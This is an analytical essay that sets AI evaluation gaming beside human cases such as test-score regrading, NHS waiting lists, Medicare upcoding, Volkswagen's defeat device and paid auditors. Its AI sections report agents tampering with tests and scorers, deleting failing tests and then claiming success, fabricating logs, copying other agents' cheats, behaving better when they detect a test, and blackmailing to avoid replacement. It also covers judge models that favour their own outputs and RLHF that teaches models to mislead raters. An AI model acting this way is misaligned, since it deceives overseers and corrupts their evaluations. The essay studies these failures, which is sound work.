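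The authorities then stopped the regrading and moved grading out of the pupils' own schools, and the manipulation disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that the graders caused the spike at 65, because a spike caused by the design of the questions or by pupils who worked just hard enough to pass should have survived a change of graders. The reform left the reward for passing in place, so removing the graders' connection to the pupils was enough to end the manipulation.

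Teachers in New York seem to have had different motives from those in Chicago. Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* quotes the researchers as suggesting that inflating scores may have been a "cultural norm", which spared pupils a retake or the loss of a more advanced diploma. A teacher could follow that norm without expecting any reward, so an evaluator who worried only about graders with something to gain would have missed the inflation.

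The teachers did help some pupils. In the final version of the study, Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because pupils who would otherwise have relearned the material moved on without it. Dee and colleagues had also estimated that the gap in graduation rates between Black and white pupils would have been about 5 percent larger without the manipulation. Honest grading made the scores more accurate, but it helped some pupils and hurt others, and a school system adopting it may need another way to help pupils who just miss a pass.

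### Waiting lists and diagnoses

English hospitals kept the waiting lists by which the government judged them. They could leave patients out of the count for legitimate reasons, such as being too ill for surgery or having asked for a delay, and the hospital recorded the reason. In *Inappropriate Adjustments to NHS Waiting Lists* (2001), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that nine NHS trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some staff had followed established but incorrect procedures, while others appeared to have manipulated the figures deliberately. At five of the nine trusts, the adjustments were discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

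The nine cases were not a sample, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice was. The Audit Commission, a separate public auditor, published better evidence in 2003 from spot checks at 41 trusts. It found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three of them, or 7 percent, and errors in at least one performance indicator at 19. Many of the errors not proven to be deliberate could have been either fraud or honest mistakes, because an auditor who finds a patient wrongly suspended from a waiting list cannot easily tell whether the clerk knew the rule.

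Honesty is even harder to judge with diagnoses. *Upcoding* means recording patients as sicker than they are, or choosing the more serious of two defensible descriptions, because sicker patients bring in more money. The strongest study is of American insurers. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets members choose a private plan instead of the traditional program. The government pays the plan more for members with high *risk scores*, which it calculates from recorded diagnoses. If the payment for an average member were $10,000, the plan would receive $11,000 for a member with a score of 1.1. In the traditional program, most payments to doctors do not depend on the diagnoses they record.

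In *Upcoding: Evidence from Medicare on Squishy Risk Adjustment* (2020), Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton looked at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. Comparing people in private plans directly with others on Medicare would be misleading, because healthier people may prefer private plans. When some members move to private plans, the people in the county and their illnesses stay the same, so the county's average score should change only if the plans record diagnoses differently.

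A hypothetical county has 1,000 members with an average score of 1.00. Two hundred members of average health switch to private plans, which record enough extra diagnoses to raise their average score to 1.10. The county average becomes 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.10, or 1.02. Dividing the rise of 0.02 by the 20 percent who switched gives 0.10, the average amount the extra diagnoses added to their scores.

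Geruso and Layton found that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than the same people would have had in the traditional program. The higher scores cost the government billions of dollars. The difference was larger where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organization, as we would expect if insurers want more diagnoses recorded and can more easily get them from their own doctors.

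Not all of the extra diagnoses were false. Private plans may have recorded real conditions that doctors in the traditional program had no reason to write down. Medicare overpaid either way, because it had set its prices using the traditional program's records, which listed fewer diagnoses. An inspector checking individual charts could find every diagnosis defensible and miss the overpayment. The county averages show the overpayment, but not which records, if any, are wrong.

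### AI agents that can reach their own scoring

A coding agent usually runs commands on a computer, and the evaluator often leaves the tests, scoring program or correct answers on the same machine. The agent may then submit a stored answer, or change the tests or scoring so that poor work passes. This is similar to a teacher getting the exam paper in advance or changing students' answers afterward.

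METR gave the first broad account of such conduct in its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The AI agents it tested had modified tests and scoring code, found existing solutions used to check their work and exploited other loopholes. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 percent of runs on one set of AI research tasks but in under 1 percent of runs on a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. That would fit the evidence from New York, but the two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a reform that changed only the grading.

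Instructions did not reliably prevent AI models from exploiting their evaluations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces METR's results for different wordings of a request. The exploit rate was 80 percent with the original wording and 95 percent when METR asked for only the methods that the task's designer had likely intended.

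Later evaluations of newer models found similar conduct in cybersecurity tests, where an agent must break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model checked each run's reasoning and actions for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the checking model may miss some cases.

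*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a figure that seems much higher. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models a set of 23 cybersecurity tasks, and 37.1 percent of successful runs involved cheating. Some models read flags from the evaluation's own files, and others searched the internet for published solutions. The models passed 41.5 percent of runs on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15 percent of all runs, which is close to the top of the British range. Exploit rates are comparable only when they are all shares of total runs or all shares of successful runs. The 37.1 percent figure matters more to someone relying on a pass, because it means that more than a third of passes were not evidence of the skill being tested.

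Agents may also tamper with a scoring system to learn how it works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, not stealing answer keys.

### How much current models cheat

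In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on the same tests of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments, and that each variant is repeated five times. Gray Swan counts three kinds of conduct as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

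The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. Some of the results are:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
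| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the first and last rows is too large to be chance, and it isn't due to different tasks, because every model had the same ones. Small differences are less informative. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which includes the estimates for the models that scored just better than Gemini 4 Neon and almost reaches Neon's own. An average can also hide where the cheating occurs. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so could a model that cheated occasionally in all 25, but the first would be much easier to guard against.

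The rates also count harmful shortcuts that involve no false evidence. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it, but the space it freed was real. The tracker's headline figures therefore cannot show how often agents falsify their own results. They also don't predict how often agents cheat in everyday work, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios to test for cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, according to Faisal, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

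### What agents report about their own work

Outside formal tests, users often judge a coding agent by its own summary of what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring each occurred in about 2 percent of sessions.

A user asked an AI agent to convert a set of tests. The agent deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Deleting a failing test improves the results in the same way as removing a long-waiting patient from a hospital's list. Every remaining entry may be accurate, but the case that would have worsened the figure is missing. To catch either deletion, the evaluator needs a list made before the work began.

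AI agents can also invent records. ODCV-Bench gives agents a performance target that conflicts with acting properly. AI Productivity's *Benchmark Shows AI Agents Will Game Their Own Metrics When Under Pressure* describes an agent that had to keep a trucking operation's on-time deliveries above 98 percent and fabricated the drivers' rest logs. Across all the benchmark's scenarios, misconduct rates ranged from 1.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The trucking case resembles the hospital evidence because the agent was responsible for both the target and the safety record, although the benchmark's designers created the conflict deliberately.

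### How cheating spreads

Jacob and Levitt found that a class was more likely to show signs of cheating if other classes in the same school did. Teachers may have copied one another, but they may also have faced the same pressure, or one administrator may have altered several classes' papers. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the school data. With AI agents, they can control what each agent sees and so test whether agents copy one another.

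*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record.

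Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat and found that most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. This may be because agents can still learn the shortcut from the rejected submission. An evaluator who catches a cheat in a shared workspace should consider hiding it as well as refusing to reward it.

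A less controlled case at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can also expose one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the method spread within 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter reported the problem. Similarly, people outside the trusts exposed more than half of the improper adjustments in the English waiting-list cases. Such reports can reveal a false record that looks normal, if they are sent somewhere the cheating agents cannot edit.

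## Inspections that can be foreseen and auditors who depend on the audited

An outside inspector can supply a second record that the audited party cannot edit, but that record can still mislead. If the audited party knows when the inspector will measure, it can behave well only at those times, and the readings will be accurate but unrepresentative. If the audited party chooses and pays the inspector, the readings themselves may be false.

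### Air monitors that run every sixth day

Under the Clean Air Act, American counties must keep the particles in their air below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges compliance from more than 1,200 monitoring sites, most of which collect particles on filters that staff must change and send to a laboratory. The agency estimates that a site costs about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so many run every sixth day. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar before the year begins.

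*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite estimates of the particles in the air above each ten-kilometer square to compare pollution on the other five days with pollution on monitored days. The data covered 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. It hardly varied among the five unmonitored days.

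Few other causes could follow a six-day cycle, and several checks suggest that the monitoring caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants. Those monitors mostly followed the same calendar, but there was no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that the authorities later closed, the gap was about 2.1 percent while the monitor operated. It disappeared afterward because pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and changed little on the others. This suggests that someone had been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

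The average is small because most counties had no reason to act most of the time. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit, and disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Local governments usually see last month's monitor readings and factories don't, so Zou examined the public warnings in which local agencies ask residents to drive less and save energy. These were about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference amounts to about 100 of 6,232 warnings, which probably explains little of the gap. But it does show that officials responded to the monitoring schedule.

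Monitoring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Zou did detect a gap around such sites when they were far from a daily monitor. Local agencies also control more than timing. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns at convenient times and found suspicious clusters of monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

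### Comparing watched and unwatched periods

Zou's method works wherever someone can measure the unwatched periods in a way the agent cannot influence, and the inspection dates do not depend on the agent's conduct. If inspectors come only after complaints, the watched days may be unusually dirty, which would hide any gaming.

In a hypothetical example, an inspector visits a factory every sixth day for 360 days and then stops. A neighbor's sensor records pollution both during and after this period, and an analyst keeps marking every sixth day throughout.

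| Period | Every sixth day | Other days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector visiting | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Visits ended | 99 | 100 | 1 |

1. Test the first gap against chance. If daily readings have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the gap is 10 × √(1/60 + 1/300), or 1.4. A gap of 6 is more than four times that. (A real analysis would also have to allow for neighboring days resembling each other.)
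2. Subtract the gap that remains without inspections, which gives 5. The standard error of this difference is 2.0, so chance is still an unlikely explanation.
3. Compare the levels. The other days stayed at 100, while the inspection days rose from 94 to 99. The factory had therefore been holding pollution down for the inspector, and had not shifted it to other days.
4. Correct the official figure. The inspector's average was 94, but the average over all days was (94 + 5 × 100)/6, or 99. With a limit of 96, the factory passed its inspections and broke the limit.

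### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen knew in advance how its cars' emissions would be tested. To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer must send the EPA results from a standard emissions test, in which the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

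About 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice that its engineers had done this because supervisors realized they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the stricter limits due in 2007 and attract enough American buyers.

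Official checks missed the software for years because it could detect when a car was being tested, which made repeating the test of little use. Manufacturers tested some cars already in use, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory, but neither program revealed a problem.

The discovery came from measurements on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove the cars along set routes in California with portable measuring equipment and reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. California's regulators also tested two of the cars on rollers. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometer.

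| Car | Laboratory test | Averages on road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0.022 | 0.61–1.51 |
| Vehicle B | 0.016 | 0.34–0.82 |
| Vehicle C | – | 0.05–0.41 |

Vehicles A and B, the Volkswagens, passed comfortably in the laboratory but exceeded the emissions limit on every route. Vehicle C stayed near or below the limit except on a mountain road, where it emitted about ten times the allowed amount. Hard driving like this can overwhelm emissions controls even when the manufacturer has not cheated, so a difference between road and laboratory results does not always mean cheating.

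However, hills could not explain the Volkswagens' results on the highway. The laboratory test included a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the road runs began with warm engines, so emissions should have been lower on the road. The researchers had also checked the cars for faults and found none. Even so, they accused no one. They suggested that one car's catalyst might be too small, or that its settings might save the fluid used to clean the exhaust, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

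The road tests established a discrepancy, and regulators had to find its cause. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the board and the EPA investigated and demanded an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

### Whether AI models recognize tests

A language model has no schedule of its evaluations, but an evaluation may contain clues that it is one, such as an implausible scenario or the format of a familiar benchmark. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would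 rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested, and may not act on its conclusion if it does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested behavior by giving Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. They told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Because the runs were sorted by the model's own conclusion, whatever led to that conclusion may also have affected its choice.

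Schoen and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the cause in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They altered references to being tested in models' written reasoning. The models covertly broke rules less often when these references were present and more often when they were missing. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a similar experiment on the model's internal activity, in which suppressing the patterns associated with recognizing a test increased misconduct in some scenarios. These results are for models released in 2025, and newer ones may recognize tests more or less often.

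The comparison with pollution therefore holds only in part. Cars and AI models can both detect a test from its features, and both have behaved better when they did. But the satellite and road tests measured pollution during ordinary operation. The AI experiments took place entirely within evaluations and varied only what the model believed, so they can't show how much worse a model behaves in everyday use.

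### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

A firm doesn't need to recognize an inspection if the inspector will write whatever the firm wants. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court ruling required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for inaccurate reports.

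The price of an audit suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. The study covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned about half at random to a reform with four parts:

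1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. These repeat measurements are called *back-checks*.
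4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants. They did not tell the plants' auditors beforehand, and the checks did not affect the auditors' pay.

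Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the smoke from their boilers. The back-checks put the figure at 59 percent. The auditors' readings also piled up just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

| | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

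As with other cut-offs, the bunching could have had an innocent cause. Plants might have cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the regulator might have chosen a limit that most plants could barely meet. In either case, the back-check readings should have bunched too, but they did not.

Plants knew the dates of the audits but not of the back-checks, so a plant could have run its filters harder for the auditor, as Volkswagen's cars did for the laboratory. Some of the difference between the readings may reflect real but temporary reductions in pollution. Such reductions cannot explain why so many readings fell in the same narrow band, or how auditors could afford to take measurements when they were paid less than the measurements cost. Plants also knew the audit dates in advance under the reform, yet the auditors' reports changed greatly.

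### What the reform changed

Across air and water pollutants, back-checks under the old system found 56 percent of readings within the limit, while auditors reported about 85 percent. The reform cut this 29-point gap by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

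Plants in the reform then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found it 0.21 standard deviations lower than at comparison plants, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.02 to 0.40. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate partly depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

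The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate information changed what these plants did because the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

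The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant under the reform received the whole package, but two results offer hints. Reported pollution at those plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, with no similar jump elsewhere. Auditors under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent back-check of one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take higher pay without reporting more accurately, and checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditors.

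A very tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Two years may be too short to show how plants and auditors adapt, for instance whether auditors begin to collude with back-checkers.

Assigning inspectors centrally may not end their dependence on the audited party either, because they may still hope to win other business from it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities that did not choose the firms running their pollution monitors. Some cities gave their assigned firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing.

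### Judging models that favor related models

AI developers often use one language model to judge the outputs of others, and sometimes the judge is the same model or a closely related one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared such judges with human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than humans did, and an early version of Claude favored its own by about 25 percent. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to determine whether models are biased toward their own answers.

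Later work strengthened the evidence for this bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to become better or worse at recognizing their own text. The better a model could recognize its own summaries, the more it preferred them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to other models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore not remove the bias if the two models tend to be wrong about the same things.

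A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose it chooses its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons. If a reliable check shows that its answer was better in 65 of them, most of the preference was deserved, but if it was better in only 50, the judge is seriously biased. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of check in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using problems with known answers. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was often justified. But when their own answer was wrong, they were especially likely to prefer it anyway.

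Checking a judging model against known answers serves the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. Both showed that evaluations were too favorable, but for different reasons. The Gujarat auditors depended on their clients for income, and their reports changed when that dependence ended. A judging model is not paid for favorable verdicts, so changing who pays for the evaluation would not remove its bias.

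A company such as Gray Swan is more like the Gujarat auditors, because it could lose private business from AI developers over an unfavorable public result. The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to have someone else repeat a random sample of such a company's tests, but it is not evidence that the published results are biased.

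## Evaluators who cannot tell correct work from convincing work

An honest, independent evaluator may still approve bad work, because checking it properly takes more time or knowledge than the evaluator has. Patients know whether a doctor listened to them, but they usually don't know whether they needed an operation they had. If rewards depend on such judgments, agents may get better at seeming right without being right more often.

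### Students rating professors

Students can tell whether a calculus professor's lectures were clear, but they may not discover until a later engineering course whether they understood the mathematics. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compares students' ratings of their professors with their results in calculus and in later courses, using records from the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to calculus professors at random, so popular professors do not attract better students. All calculus students take the same exam, and the professors grade it together, each marking the same questions for every student. Students must take the later courses that build on calculus even if they did badly in it.

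Carrell and West estimated how much each professor raised students' marks in calculus and then in the later courses. The later marks work as an audit measure because students earned them after rating the professor. Professors who raised calculus marks more tended to get better ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.36, but those who raised later marks more tended to get worse ratings, with a correlation of −0.31. The professor who ranked last for later marks ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus marks.

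Neither the ratings nor the calculus exam showed what became clear in the later courses. An administrator who checked the ratings against the exam would have found that they broadly agreed, and might have wrongly concluded that the ratings were sound.

The differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or in the later courses. It is also uncertain whether professors who raised calculus marks tended to lower marks in the later courses. The rank correlation between the individual estimates is −0.68, but the variances in Carrell and West's model imply only about −0.15, which could be due to chance. The results come from one academy and one introductory subject.

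The study also does not show that professors changed their teaching to win better ratings. They had all seen the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it, and students may simply have liked the professors who helped them get good marks. The study is evidence of a blind spot in student ratings, but it would take other evidence to show whether anyone exploits it.

### Patients rating doctors

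*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which American adults rated their care from 0 to 10 and said how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In the following year, care for the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8 percent more than care for the least satisfied quarter. Among 36,428 people followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied quarter had a 26 percent higher risk of death than the least satisfied (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 53 percent).

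Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that carry risks and bring little benefit. They cited earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order such services, including scans for back pain. But their study was observational, so satisfied patients may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

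The obvious suspicion is that sick patients see more of their doctors and come to value them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for many measures of health, and when they left out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor, the excess risk grew to 44 percent. Hays (2015), in *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, was unconvinced and presented a reanalysis of the same data by Xu and colleagues. It found three problems:

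- Only 21 percent of the deaths came from causes that medical care could have prevented, and the association was statistically significant only for the other deaths.
- More than half of the most satisfied patients gave lower ratings a year later. Those who stayed in the top quarter had a risk only 9 percent higher than those who stayed in the bottom quarter, a difference that could easily be chance.
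- Of the individual questions, only the one about spending enough time was clearly related to deaths, and doctors may spend more time with sicker patients.

The first objection is weaker than it looks. The estimated excess risk was similar for preventable deaths (23 percent) and other deaths (26 percent). There were only about 270 preventable deaths, too few for a precise estimate. Unnecessary treatment could also cause deaths that a list of preventable causes would not include.

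Several of the original researchers returned to the question with a larger sample in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). Of the 92,952 adults they studied, 907 died within two years. When the researchers adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than others. When they also adjusted for health status, the most satisfied quarter had 57 percent higher odds of dying. This association appeared only among women.

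One possible reason is that patients reported their own health. A contented person may describe the same illness more cheerfully than a discontented one. If so, among patients who report equal health, the satisfied ones would actually be sicker, and they would die more often even if their doctors did nothing wrong.

Other evidence also counts against the explanation that pleasing patients harms them. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that groups of patients who received more care of little medical benefit did not give meaningfully better ratings. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier research and found that better patient experiences were associated with better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. These studies are also largely observational,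 but together they make it doubtful that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. Patients are the best judges of whether a doctor explained things clearly, but a good rating for that is weak evidence that the treatment was right.

### Training models to satisfy hurried raters

Carrell and West, and Fenton and colleagues, measured existing ratings without changing how strongly anyone pursued approval. Wen and colleagues changed this by training language models with RLHF on two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge the argument and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a program for a difficult problem, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues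 counted a program as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem.

The training used three different rewards, two for reading and one for programming:

1. The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in the same kind of reading task.
2. The *general* reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses and vote for the better one.
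3. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark and 0 if it did not. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this reward imitated them. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, while the correlation between one rater and another was 0.63.

The reading raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming raters were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues first hired more people, then dismissed those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. They paid more for correct verdicts, never showed a rater the same question twice and did not reveal whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

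Training made the models more persuasive but barely more accurate. The *false positive rate* in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rater error rate before | Rater error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
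| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the false positive rate rose by 24 points, and raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. In programming, the false positive rate rose by 18 points.

The raters' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading model often defended a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or switched from arguing for one option to arguing for the other. Afterward its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so raters gave up reading it and relied on their tests. One of its programs passed all three of a rater's tests but only 32.6 percent of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for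 the same problem passed 58.1 percent, but its code was clear enough for the rater to see the mistake.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of raters, depending on the reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning as such.

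They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

### What the re-examination found

How much these results matter depends on whether the training resembled ordinary practice, as Wen and colleagues said it did. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), examined the code and concluded that the training did not. They reproduced the training result for the general reward, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But the trained model gave the same letter for almost all its answers, A in some runs and B in others.

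The cause seemed to be that the model could not read most of the story. The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, although the model could have taken in 4,096. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

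Wen and colleagues wanted to study work that is harder to assess, but cutting the stories also made the task harder to do. The model usually had no honest way to find the answer and could increase its reward only by arguing better for a guess.

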